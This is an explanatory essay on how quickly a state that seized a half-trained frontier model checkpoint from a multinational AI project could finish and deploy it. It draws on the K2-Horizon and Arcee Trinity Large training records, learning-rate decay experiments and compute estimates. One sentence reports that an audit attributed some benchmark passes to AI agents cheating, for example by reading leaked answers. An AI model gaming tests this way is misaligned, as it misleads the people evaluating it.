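# How far a seized mid-run checkpoint is from a deployable frontier AI system

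## What a seized mid-run checkpoint contains and what it lacks

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model in training. It holds the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and usually the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. Training a large model takes weeks or months on hardware that breaks down regularly, so developers save checkpoints at short intervals and restart from the latest one after a failure. A mid-run checkpoint is one saved before the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

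Suppose that several countries jointly train a frontier model at sites across their territories, and that one of them, the host state, seizes the site on its soil, which holds a complete mid-run checkpoint. The host now has a model that has trained on perhaps half of its planned text. It lacks the rest of the run, the later training that makes a model useful and, if they have gone home, the engineers. How fast could the host close each of these gaps, and is the unfinished model worth having even if it doesn't?

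### Why anyone plans for a seizure

The philosopher William MacAskill sketched a project of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the project: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Half of the data centres would be in the US and the rest in the other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine could use. The project would also encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before decryption. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests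 using Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that, for example, any six of nine can rebuild it but five reveal nothing.

MacAskill worries that the US might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The proposal does not discuss a smaller host that seizes a half-finished run. The same safeguards would apply, but they may fail. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept shared kill switches, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Under that variant, a host that seized a site would keep the chips it owned. Encryption protects a stored model well enough but leaves a gap during training, when the chips ordinarily work on decrypted weights.

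Multi-country training already exists on a small scale. By 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the US had trained shared models in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* by exchanging only weights. When one site dropped off the network, the others continued training locally from the latest update they had. Every site in such a design has a working copy of the model, so a host that cut off its own site would still have that copy. The organisers do not expect to attempt a frontier-scale model before summer 2027, and then only if they find the chips and the money.

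### What is in the checkpoint

The best-documented recent run comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, whose K2 Team published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of six models along with *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of them, 23 billion, for each token (the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one).

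Pretraining this model took 450,000 steps, and the team saved a checkpoint about every 250. A government that seized the latest checkpoint at a random moment would lose at most 0.06% of the run. The finished weights are 758 gigabytes. A full training checkpoint is larger because training keeps the weights at higher precision and the optimizer stores two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, the checkpoint is roughly 4.5 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

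The optimizer state is useful but not essential for continuing a run. Partway through pretraining, the team discarded it, kept only the weights, and brought the learning rate (the size of each training step) back up over 1,000 steps before training for another 239,000. They also changed the mix of training text then, so a host would not need the original corpus to continue the run if it had a good one of its own. The checkpoint contains no training text, and K2's published training data amount to 21.6 terabytes.

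Few mid-run checkpoints are public. Arcee AI released one for Trinity Large, the 400-billion-parameter model described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

### From random weights to a product

A model starts as random numbers, and its output is noise. **Pretraining** trains it to predict the next token in a large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and its ability to use language. K2's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Other models generated about 10 trillion of those tokens.

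**Learning-rate decay**, also called annealing or cooldown, makes each update to the model's weights smaller towards the end of training so that the model settles. The K2 team held the rate constant to the end of pretraining, averaged the last four checkpoints they had set aside, and only then lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak. A mid-run checkpoint normally predates the decay, so its test scores probably understate what it has learned.

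**Mid-training** continues the same next-token training on better text, with more reasoning, code and long documents. For K2, this took another 1.9 trillion tokens, in four stages. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the last, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%. Part of mid-training is **context extension**, which lengthens the passage a model can take in at once. K2's limit rose from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that most developers stop at 128,000, in two steps, and that training budgets for the extension range from 20 billion to 800 billion tokens.

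The result is a base model, and everything after it is post-training. **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of good answers. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a move from "next-token prediction over raw text to structured question-answer interactions". In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training favours those that scored well. Most developers fine-tune first, but K2's largest model had reinforcement learning first. The team trained five copies separately on subjects such as search and tool use, merged them in a few minutes, and then did a last round of fine-tuning.

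**Safety tuning** teaches the model to refuse some requests and to behave as its developer intends. It involves trade-offs. K2-Horizon refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor did, but somewhat more attempts to trick it succeed. **Serving** means running the finished model so that people or programs can use it. The K2 weights fit in one eight-chip server of the type that trained them. Compressing most of the weights to four bits cuts their size from 706 to 214 gibibytes and lowers the model's average score on the team's tests by about half a point.

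### How a base model answers

A user might ask, "What is the boiling point of water at the top of Mont Blanc?" (an invented example, not a recorded prompt). A post-trained model replies that it is about 85 °C, because the air pressure is lower up there. A base model continues the text with whatever is likely to follow. Since such questions often appear in school quizzes, it may well add four multiple-choice options and then a question about the Matterhorn. The base model still contains the knowledge, and will probably fill in 85 °C if someone rewrites the prompt as a quiz with a few questions already answered and a blank after the last.

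On longer tasks the difference is harder to get around with a clever prompt. The K2 team followed their largest model through Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a live computer terminal. It passed 37.8% of attempts at the end of mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and 70.2% after fine-tuning. (An audit put 24 of the 500 final passes down to cheating, such as reading a leaked answer. Without them the figure is 66.9%.)

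Some of the gain came from simple habits, such as waiting. In 12.9% of attempts, the mid-trained model got stuck in a loop, repeatedly sending interrupt commands to a program that was merely slow. Reinforcement learning barely changed that rate, and fine-tuning cut it to below 1%. The training examples seem to explain the difference. The terminal sessions in the last stage of mid-training contained 446 moments when the screen had not changed, and the agent didn't wait at any of them, whereas it waited 70% of the time in the fine-tuning examples.

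K2's starting point of 37.8% is a generous estimate of where a seized checkpoint would start. K2's mid-training data already included instructions, conversations and records of AI agents at work, and its base model scored 92.1% on an instruction-following test, close to the scores of finished competitors. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would have been trained on almost none of that material.

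### Four measures of distance

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) names compute, talent and data as the core inputs to a frontier model. The same three inputs, with talent taken to mean know-how, measure how far a checkpoint is from a product. Calendar time is a fourth measure, because other developers keep making progress in the meantime.

**Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that remain. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of training tokens. Applied to K2's largest model it gives:

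| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 87% |
| Mid-training, with decay and context extension | 1.9 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 11% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.33 | 4.7 × 10²² | 2% |

A host that seized this run halfway through pretraining would still need about 56% of the total training compute, or 30% if it seized the run four-fifths of the way through. The formula somewhat undercounts the late stages, since long passages take more compute per token, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes to generating attempts.

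**Calendar time** depends on more than compute. K2's post-training ran for 13.3 days, 4.7 of them reinforcement learning and 8.6 fine-tuning. That figure excludes the time spent preparing data, testing recipes and waiting for machines, where a newcomer would probably be slowest. It also depends on having enough chips to train the specialised copies side by side. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were between three and more than six months behind the closed frontier. A host that needs longer than that to finish its checkpoint might do as well to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

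**Data** means the text for the rest of pretraining and the worked examples, tasks and automatic graders for post-training. Other models can supply much of this data. The K2 team generated its fine-tuning examples mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, both Chinese models.

**Know-how** is the hardest of the four to quantify. During K2's pretraining, the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, sometimes rose sharply without warning. Around step 199,540, the run kept failing at almost the same place when the team restarted it from the nearest checkpoint. It got past that point only after the team went back a further 3,500 steps. Soon afterwards it got stuck again and restarted more than forty times from a single checkpoint before an engineer chose an earlier one. A host whose only checkpoint was the seized one would have no earlier one to restart from.

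A newcomer also cannot easily tell how good its checkpoint is. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from tests on base models at Nvidia how well each would do after post-training. The test scores did not match the later results closely enough to guide their decisions, so they instead gave every candidate the same short round of fine-tuning and compared the results.

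### Three types of host

A state's capability depends on its chips, its engineers and its access to other models, whether by download or through a paid service. Hosts fall roughly into three types.

A state with a large AI industry has all of these. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the US had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Such a government could give the checkpoint to people who finish models like this for a living, and MacAskill's locks are meant to prevent this.

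A wealthy host may have many chips but few people who can build models. The United Arab Emirates, which may seem the obvious example, does have model builders. A team in Abu Dhabi made K2-Horizon, taking a model through every stage from random weights to release, though its largest model trails closed ones (70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 80.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna). A host that does lack model builders may not be able to buy that expertise quickly. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had abundant chips and data but appears to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Finishing someone else's model should be easier than inventing one, though how much easier is an open question.

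The remaining type of host has little of either. Only a handful of countries can develop competitive frontier models, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and most of the others with model projects adapt open-weight models to their own languages and culture. Such a host would have staff with some fine-tuning experience and, if the kill switches failed and the power stayed on, the seized site. How much the site's chips would help depends on what they are and how much of the run is left. The host's most realistic course may be to share the checkpoint with a better-equipped ally, in which case the relevant chips and engineers are the ally's.

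## Trinity Large: one model from mid-run checkpoint to finished product

The closest public equivalent of a seized checkpoint comes from Arcee AI, a San Francisco company of about 30 people. In 2026 it released four versions of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion for each token. One version is a checkpoint saved well before the end of pretraining. The versions were tested on overlapping benchmarks, so comparing their scores gives a fair idea of what a host would have on the day of the seizure and how much each later stage would add.

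Three versions came out on 27 January 2026, with a launch post, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*:

- TrueBase is the mid-run checkpoint, from 10 trillion tokens into the run and before learning-rate decay.
- Base is the finished base model, after 17 trillion tokens, decay and context extension.
- Preview is Base with light post-training, enough to hold a conversation and use tools.

Thinking, which had full reasoning post-training, followed on 1 April. It works through a problem in writing before it answers.

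### How Arcee trained it

Arcee had the money to rent 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips for just over 30 days. Pretraining took 33 days, not counting context extension and post-training. The company puts the total cost of developing four models in six months at $20 million, including salaries, data and storage. That figure dates from January, so it leaves out most of the work on Thinking.

A partner company, DatologyAI, assembled a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee used 17 trillion of them. More than 8 trillion tokens of the corpus were synthetic, or written by other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. The method builds on Maini, Dorna and colleagues' *BeyondWeb* (2025). DatologyAI selected good documents and had models rewrite them, for instance as questions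 and answers or in the tone of a textbook. According to VentureBeat, the aim was to condense the same information into fewer tokens. DatologyAI did this work on a separate cluster, using up to 2,048 H100 chips at a time.

A host that seized such a run at the TrueBase stage would need another 7 trillion tokens of text. Whether it had that text would depend on how the project stored it. Trinity's training software converted documents to tokens during training, so the cluster needed access to them, but a project that feared a seizure could deliver them a little at a time. If the synthetic share was the same throughout, a model wrote about 2.8 trillion of the remaining 7 trillion tokens. A host without them could now download K2's published training data, which contain even more synthetic text.

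Ordinary web text would probably be a poor substitute. For DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026), the company trained models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on a trillion curated tokens. They were competitive with strong public models on multilingual tests and needed between a quarter and a tenth of the training compute. (DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this result.)

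Arcee divided pretraining into three phases and increased the share of mathematics, code and science from one to the next. The launch post gives their sizes as 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, which puts TrueBase exactly at the end of phase one. But the technical report gives a ratio of 13:4:3, or about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion tokens for a 17-trillion-token run, which puts TrueBase about a trillion tokens before the end of phase one. On either set of figures, at least 85% of the text that TrueBase lacks came from the last two phases.

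The learning rate climbed for 2,000 steps, stayed at its peak until some time after TrueBase, and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. It fell further, to a twentieth, during context extension, when Arcee trained on 117 billion tokens of mostly longer documents. Arcee lengthened the passages from 8,000 tokens to 256,000 in a single jump, because going up in steps brought no improvement. On a test of retrieving one of several items hidden in a long text, the model then scored 99.4% at 256,000 tokens and 97.6% at 512,000, a length it had never trained on. The extension used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining, so it would not delay a host for long if the host had suitable documents.

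### The first ten days

The final run had no loss spikes, but the attempts before it failed. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview published on release day, Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, recalled that the first ten days went well, with graphs much like those of the company's smaller models. After around a trillion tokens, the model's experts "would start to go crazy".

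Experts are the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer in Trinity has 256 to choose from, and a component called the router picks four for each token. If the router starts to favour a few of them, the rest get too little training to be of use. Developers guard against this by giving each expert a bias, a number that makes the router more or less likely to pick it. The usual rule compares the number of tokens an expert received, n, with the average for all experts, n̄, and moves the bias up or down by a fixed amount:

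new bias = old bias + γ × sign(n̄ − n)

In Arcee's early attempts, the loads drifted apart in spite of this rule. Some experts collapsed, and both the loss and the test scores stopped improving. The team tried a lower learning rate and two smaller adjustments. Each helped for a while, and then the trouble came back. With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes at once:

1. It replaced the balancing rule with one whose steps shrink as the loads even out.
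2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic for the main calculations.
3. It added z-loss, a penalty that stops the model's raw output scores from growing without limit.
4. It added a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single passage.
5. It doubled the number of ordinary layers, which have no experts to choose between, from three to six.
6. It stopped tokens from drawing on unrelated documents that happened to share a passage with them.

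The new balancing rule compares an expert's token count, n, with the average, n̄, by computing v = (n̄ − n)/n̄. It then moves the expert's bias by λ × tanh(2v), where λ is 0.0005. An expert with twice the average number of tokens has v = −1, so its bias falls by 96% of the maximum step. An expert with 10% too many has v = −0.1, so its bias falls by only 20% of that step. The old rule would have moved both biases by the same amount, so the biases could never quite settle. The new rule also averages each step with earlier ones to reduce noise.

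The loads stayed even after that. Nobody knows which of the six changes were necessary, because Arcee had no time to test them separately.

A checkpoint does not contain this kind of know-how. A host would inherit the fixes along with the code, but it might not know why they were there or which of them it could safely change. The clearest case is the z-loss penalty. Arcee meant to give it a weight of 0.0001, but a bug set the weight to zero. When the raw scores kept growing, the team tried to switch the penalty on partway through the run and found that any weight above 0.000001, a hundredth of the intended value, destabilised the model. An engineer who took over the site before that discovery and fixed the bug by restoring the intended weight could have wrecked the run.

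The team also kept changing the training setup after the TrueBase stage. Just before phase three, it changed how the software shuffled documents because long ones had been dominating whole batches. Step-to-step variation in loss then fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data changed at the same time. A host could finish the run without this improvement, but it would be making such decisions without anyone who had seen the earlier failures.

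### Scores at each stage

The TrueBase and Base scores come from the pages Arcee AI published with the weights, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base*. The Preview scores come from the launch post and the technical report, and the Thinking scores come from Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*. All scores are percentages, and a dash means these sources give no score.

| Test | TrueBase | Base | Preview | Thinking |
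|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 81.0 | 83.3 | – | – |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.2 | – |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with more reasoning) | 51.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 80.4 | 91.4 | – | – |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 65.2 | – | – |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 81.0 | 88.6 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 76.3 |
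| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | – | – | 24 | 96.3 |

Arcee tested TrueBase and Base under the same settings, so their scores are directly comparable. For most of these tests, the prompt included a few solved examples. Preview and Thinking don't need them, and Thinking also reasons at length before it answers. The jump on GPQA Diamond from 43.9 to 63.3 therefore reflects a change in test method as well as a better model. The method can change the score even for a single checkpoint. TrueBase scored 40.9 on GPQA Diamond when Arcee compared the probabilities it gave to the four options, and 37.9 when it had to write out its answer.

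TrueBase already had most of Base's knowledge, with 97% of its score on TriviaQA and 95% on MMLU. It was much further behind in mathematics, with 74% of Base's score on MATH500. These ratios slightly understate what the late stages added to knowledge, because TrueBase already answered 81% of TriviaQA questions correctly and had less room to improve. Between TrueBase and Base, the error rate fell by 12% on TriviaQA, 19% on MMLU, 30% on MMLU-Pro, 33% on MATH500 and 56% on GSM8K. By this measure, mathematics still improved more than knowledge, but the contrast is weaker.

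GPQA Diamond fits this pattern less well. It requires a lot of reasoning, yet the score rose by only three points between TrueBase and Base. The standard error on each score is about 3.5 points, so the true gain could be zero or several times the measured one. The large improvements on this test came with post-training.

A state that wanted TrueBase for obscure technical knowledge could find larger gaps than its high TriviaQA score suggests. Rare facts may not appear many times in 10 trillion tokens, as common ones do. Even Preview, which had the full 17 trillion tokens of training, scored only 24% on SimpleQA, a test of deliberately hard factual questions.

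The extra training between TrueBase and Base changed the amount of text, the kind of text and the learning rate all at once, so Trinity's scores can't isolate the effect of each. The scores do support the rough conclusion that a host that seized the model at 10 trillion tokens would have had most of Base's everyday factual knowledge but much less of its mathematical ability.

### How long the missing tokens would take

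TrueBase lacked 7 of 17 trillion tokens, or 41% of pretraining. At the run's average speed, the time needed on the same cluster is:

33 days × 7/17 = 13.6 days

That is about two weeks on 2,048 B300 chips, or roughly 670,000 GPU-hours. If the project had divided the chips evenly among four sites, a host with one site's share would need 54 days. This assumes that a quarter of the chips would work at a quarter of the speed, which is reasonable as long as the model fits comfortably in their memory.

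Two details suggest that the estimate is slightly high. Arcee increased the number of tokens per step after 4.9 trillion tokens to speed up training, and a later software upgrade made it about 5% faster, so the last 7 trillion tokens were probably processed faster than average. The 33 days may also include the ten bad days at the start. If so, the successful run took only about 23 days, and the remaining training would take nine or ten days on the full cluster or five to six weeks on a quarter of it.

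Training would take longer on older chips. Atkins told VentureBeat that pretraining on Hopper chips, the generation before the B300's, would probably have taken two to three months. If Atkins was assuming the same number of chips, the missing 41% would take roughly four to five weeks, or 14 to 21 weeks on a quarter as many.

The host could also stop early and go straight to post-training. Arcee recommends starting from Base for fine-tuning, because decay usually makes a model respond better to fine-tuning. Atkins told Interconnects that developers of recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen have used something like the last 30% of training to prepare them for reinforcement learning, and that he finds those models much easier to improve than older ones. Arcee built both Preview and Thinking on Base, so Trinity offers no direct measure of what a post-trained TrueBase could do.

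### From Base to Thinking

Arcee did little post-training on Preview because pretraining had taken up most of its time on the cluster. The team fine-tuned Base on public examples and examples of its own, some of them written by stronger models. Many of the coding examples recorded an AI agent's edits, commands and test results, so that the model would learn to check its code and try again. The team then ran a short round of reinforcement learning.

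Even this was enough to make the model useful. Atkins (2026) reported in *Trinity-Large-Thinking* that Preview handled 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Arcee offered Preview for free, which must have increased its use. A government that needed a usable model quickly could settle for one at this stage.

Thinking came out 64 days after Preview. Atkins described it as the result of two months spent improving and scaling up the company's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the rise on AIME from 24% to 96.3% came before Preview's release, when Arcee was already training a reasoning version. In the interview published that day, Atkins put the reasoning version's scores in the mid-80s on AIME, at 75% on GPQA Diamond and at 82% on MMLU-Pro. The remaining weeks added about ten points on AIME and between one and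 two on each of the other tests. The more important improvements were in long tasks, where Atkins says Thinking is far better than Preview at using tools over many steps and following instructions.

In late January, Arcee had two models built on the same pretrained base, one scoring 24% on AIME and the other in the mid-80s. On a test like this, knowing how to train a model to reason would help a host more than extra pretraining would.

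Arcee post-trained Preview on the same B300 cluster it had used for pretraining. For Thinking, it used 1,152 H100s, which are older chips, and fewer of them. By January, its post-training dataset had grown to 230 billion tokens. At the speed of the pretraining run, the B300 cluster would take about half a day to process that dataset once. Reinforcement learning requires additional compute, but compute is probably not the main reason the work took months. Arcee had to build the data, tasks and software, and then find out what worked.

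Some of the difficulty is specific to mixture-of-experts models. In reinforcement learning, one program usually runs the model to produce attempts and another adjusts the model's weights. Varun Singh, who led pretraining at Arcee, told Interconnects that the two programs can route the same token to different experts, which makes training less stable. Arcee had also had trouble fine-tuning its two smaller mixture-of-experts models on a separate set of chips, so it kept Preview on the pretraining cluster and added fine-tuning to the pretraining software.

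Trinity Large probably took between three and four months to go from mid-run checkpoint to finished product. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, published with the smaller models in December 2025, says that Trinity Large was then in training. The run would therefore have passed 10 trillion tokens between mid-December and early January, and Thinking was ready on 1 April.

### How far the case applies to a seizure

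A host would probably be slower than Arcee. Thirteen of the company's researchers worked on the model every day, and the technical report credits another 30 people at DatologyAI. Arcee had spent its first two years working only on post-training, and it had practiced for the large run by training two smaller models. One took a little over 30 days to train on 512 chips, and the other took about 45 days. By the time the team reached 10 trillion tokens, it had gotten past the worst failures, the code worked, and DatologyAI had designed the remaining data.

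Arcee also had help that a government might lose by seizing a site. The B300s failed often because they were new, and firmware updates gradually reduced the faults. At one point the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. A host government on bad terms with its suppliers would not get this support. Arcee learned from its customers too. Atkins credits the people who used Preview in its first two months with helping to shape Thinking, and a state that kept its model secret would have far fewer users.

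However, Arcee had little experience with pretraining. It released its first model trained from scratch in July 2025, when its own post-training cluster had 64 H100s. Atkins says Arcee took about a year to go from never having pretrained a model to releasing Trinity. A wealthy host with chips but few model builders could find this somewhat encouraging, especially since it can now read Arcee's description of what went wrong. It would still need to find a dozen or so people as good as Arcee's, and a year is a long time to spend learning while other developers move ahead.

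Trinity is also small for a frontier model, and Thinking trailed the best closed models when it was released. On GPQA Diamond, Thinking scored 76.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the scores were 63.2% and 75.6%. Thinking came much closer on agent tasks, and it led 88% to 82% on one test of airline customer service. Arcee called Preview "an extremely young post-train" compared with competitors whose reinforcement learning goes on for months.

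The difference in scale matters most for the missing part of pretraining. Trinity's pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula C ≈ 6ND. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model that uses 41 billion parameters for each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eight times as many. If a host seized a run of that size with 41% still to go, Arcee's cluster would need about 16 weeks to finish it at the speed it reached with Trinity. A quarter of the cluster would need about 15 months.

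## Experiments with unfinished checkpoints: stop early, train on, or move to reinforcement learning

A host facing months of further pretraining could instead lower the learning rate immediately and accept the resulting base model, or skip the remaining pretraining and start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint as it is. Trinity's late stages changed several things at once, but other researchers have varied the text, token count and learning rate separately, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their results are better evidence of which choices matter than of the exact gains in frontier models.

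### Stopping early

How easily a run can stop early depends on its learning-rate schedule. Under a cosine schedule, long the standard, the rate falls along a cosine curve over the whole run, usually to 10% of its peak. The developer has to fix the run's length beforehand, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a mid-run checkpoint has "already undergone partial decay". On such a schedule, Trinity's learning rate would have fallen to about 43% of its peak after 10 of 17 trillion tokens.

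A warmup-stable-decay schedule is more flexible. The rate climbs briefly, stays at its peak for most of the run and drops at the end. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that this matched a well-tuned cosine schedule. Their best curve for the drop was:

learning rate = peak × (1 − √(s/S))

Here S is the number of steps in the decay and s is the number taken so far. The rate falls to half its peak a quarter of the way through the decay, to 29% at the halfway point and to zero at the end. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that a straight line starting at 70% of the peak worked as well as this curve.

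A learning-rate decay can start from any checkpoint saved during the flat part of the schedule, even long after the checkpoint was saved. Trinity was still in the flat part at 10 trillion tokens, and K2's largest model stayed there until the end of pretraining. A host that seized either run midway could therefore have turned the checkpoint into a finished base model without completing the run.

The loss falls slowly during the flat part and sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing training to following a river along the bottom of a steep valley. The model's position represents its weights, and its height represents its loss. The river bed slopes down, so lasting progress comes from moving downstream. Each batch of text pushes the model in a slightly different direction. At a high learning rate, the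 model moves downstream quickly but bounces between the hillsides, well above the river. Lowering the rate shrinks the bounces, and the model settles near the river. On this account, much of the sudden improvement comes from progress the model had already made.

The evidence for this comes from small models. When Wen and colleagues blended the weights of two checkpoints from the flat part, the loss dipped in between, as if the two sat on opposite sides of a valley, but between two checkpoints from the decay it fell steadily. In a toy model of language, they also found that the more predictable tokens were learned in the flat part, while the decay helped more with uncertain ones. Predictable tokens often carry facts in real text, so this would fit TrueBase's strong score on general knowledge, although the change in Trinity's training text may explain the pattern just as well.

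Developers usually give 10 to 20% of the run to the decay. Wen and colleagues found that the exact share made little difference as long as it was near 10%. Hägele and colleagues saw the benefit level off at about 20%, and in a long run a decay of only 5% nearly matched a full cosine schedule. Nvidia used 20% for the 121-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which decayed over the last 5 trillion of its 25 trillion tokens. At Trinity's average speed, a host starting from 10 trillion tokens would need:

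| Plan | Extra tokens (trillions) | Arcee's full cluster | A quarter of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay over 5% of the shortened run | 0.5 | 1 day | 4 days |
| Decay over 10% | 1.1 | 2 days | 9 days |
| Decay over 20% | 2.5 | 5 days | 19 days |
| Train on to 17 trillion tokens | 7 | 14 days | 54 days |

The saving matters more for larger runs. For a run the size of Inkling, a 10% decay would cut the time on Arcee's cluster from 16 weeks to about two and a half. One risk is that the checkpoint was saved shortly after a spike in the loss, when Wen and colleagues warn against starting a decay.

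### Averaging checkpoints instead

If the host finds several checkpoints from the flat part on the disks, it may be able to skip the decay by averaging their weights. Suppose a run saved four checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the changes from each to the next. Then:

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

Averaging checkpoints equally gives later changes less weight, much as a linear decay in the learning rate would. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out which unequal averaging weights would imitate other decay curves. The match is only approximate, because training at a falling rate would have changed the model somewhat differently.

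Averaging checkpoints works well in practice, at least in place of a short decay. For *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance Seed split a 13-billion-parameter model's training run at 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept a constant learning rate and the other decayed it, each for another 250 billion tokens. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch clearly outperformed the decayed branch at first and roughly matched it later. Tian and colleagues started from a 16-billion-parameter model already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and gave both branches 400 billion tokens of high-quality text. The averaged model scored 64.0 across their tests and the decayed one 62.7.

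Averaging seems less able to replace a long decay. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that averaging added two to four points during the flat part of the run, but that this advantage largely disappeared by the end of the 5-trillion-token decay. In tests on a smaller Nvidia model, averages designed to imitate decays of 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens did no better than real decays. Hägele and colleagues found in 2024 that averaging closed only part of the gap between a model without decay and one with it.

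The checkpoints also have to be far enough apart. ByteDance found that a spacing of about 80 billion tokens worked best for a 100-billion-parameter model, so the ten checkpoints it usually averaged would span more than 700 billion tokens. A project that deleted its old checkpoints to save space, or to limit what a host could seize, would leave too few to average. The host could still continue training at a constant learning rate and save new ones, but that would take about as long as a short decay.

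### Whether to decay before fine-tuning

Decay improves a base model's scores, but the host wants a model that performs well after post-training. Two groups argued in March 2026 that an undecayed checkpoint may be the better starting point for that training.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens of web text and 4 million tokens of specialised text (mathematics, code or instructions). The standard method finished pretraining, including the learning-rate decay, and then fine-tuned on the specialised text with a fresh optimizer and a new schedule. The alternative used a single schedule, with the specialised text at the end, during the decay. To match the alternative's loss, the standard method would have needed 2.8 times as much specialised text for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics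 and 9.9 times for code.

Kotha and Liang infer that fine-tuning would work better from a checkpoint taken before learning-rate decay, and they ask developers to release one with its optimizer state. A seized mid-run checkpoint usually contains both the pre-decay weights and the optimizer state. But their main comparison changed the schedule and kept the optimizer state at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The models were also tiny.

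Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea more directly with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models trained without learning rate decay scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best decayed ones. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them. In further experiments that added mid-training, a 2-trillion-token run, or both, they led by 0.7 to 1.4 points. This is probably because decay leaves a model at a point where small changes to its weights, such as those made by fine-tuning, raise the loss quickly.

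This contradicts Arcee's advice to fine-tune from the decayed model. Arcee was working with a much larger model but published no comparison. Yano and colleagues measured only small gains and didn't test reinforcement learning. A host with a few days of computing time could try both routes and keep the better model. If it had to choose, it could put its best post-training examples into the decay, which is close to what Kotha and Liang did.

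### Training on

The usual tool for estimating what more text would add is the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and named after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training set. The loss is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The host isn't changing the size of the model, so only the last term matters. With the 2022 values, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, it comes to:

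- 0.0941 nats at 10 trillion tokens
- 0.0811 nats at 17 trillion tokens

The difference is 0.013 nats, which means the extra 7 trillion tokens would raise the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 1.3% on average. Halving the last term from its value at 10 trillion tokens would take about 12 times as much text.

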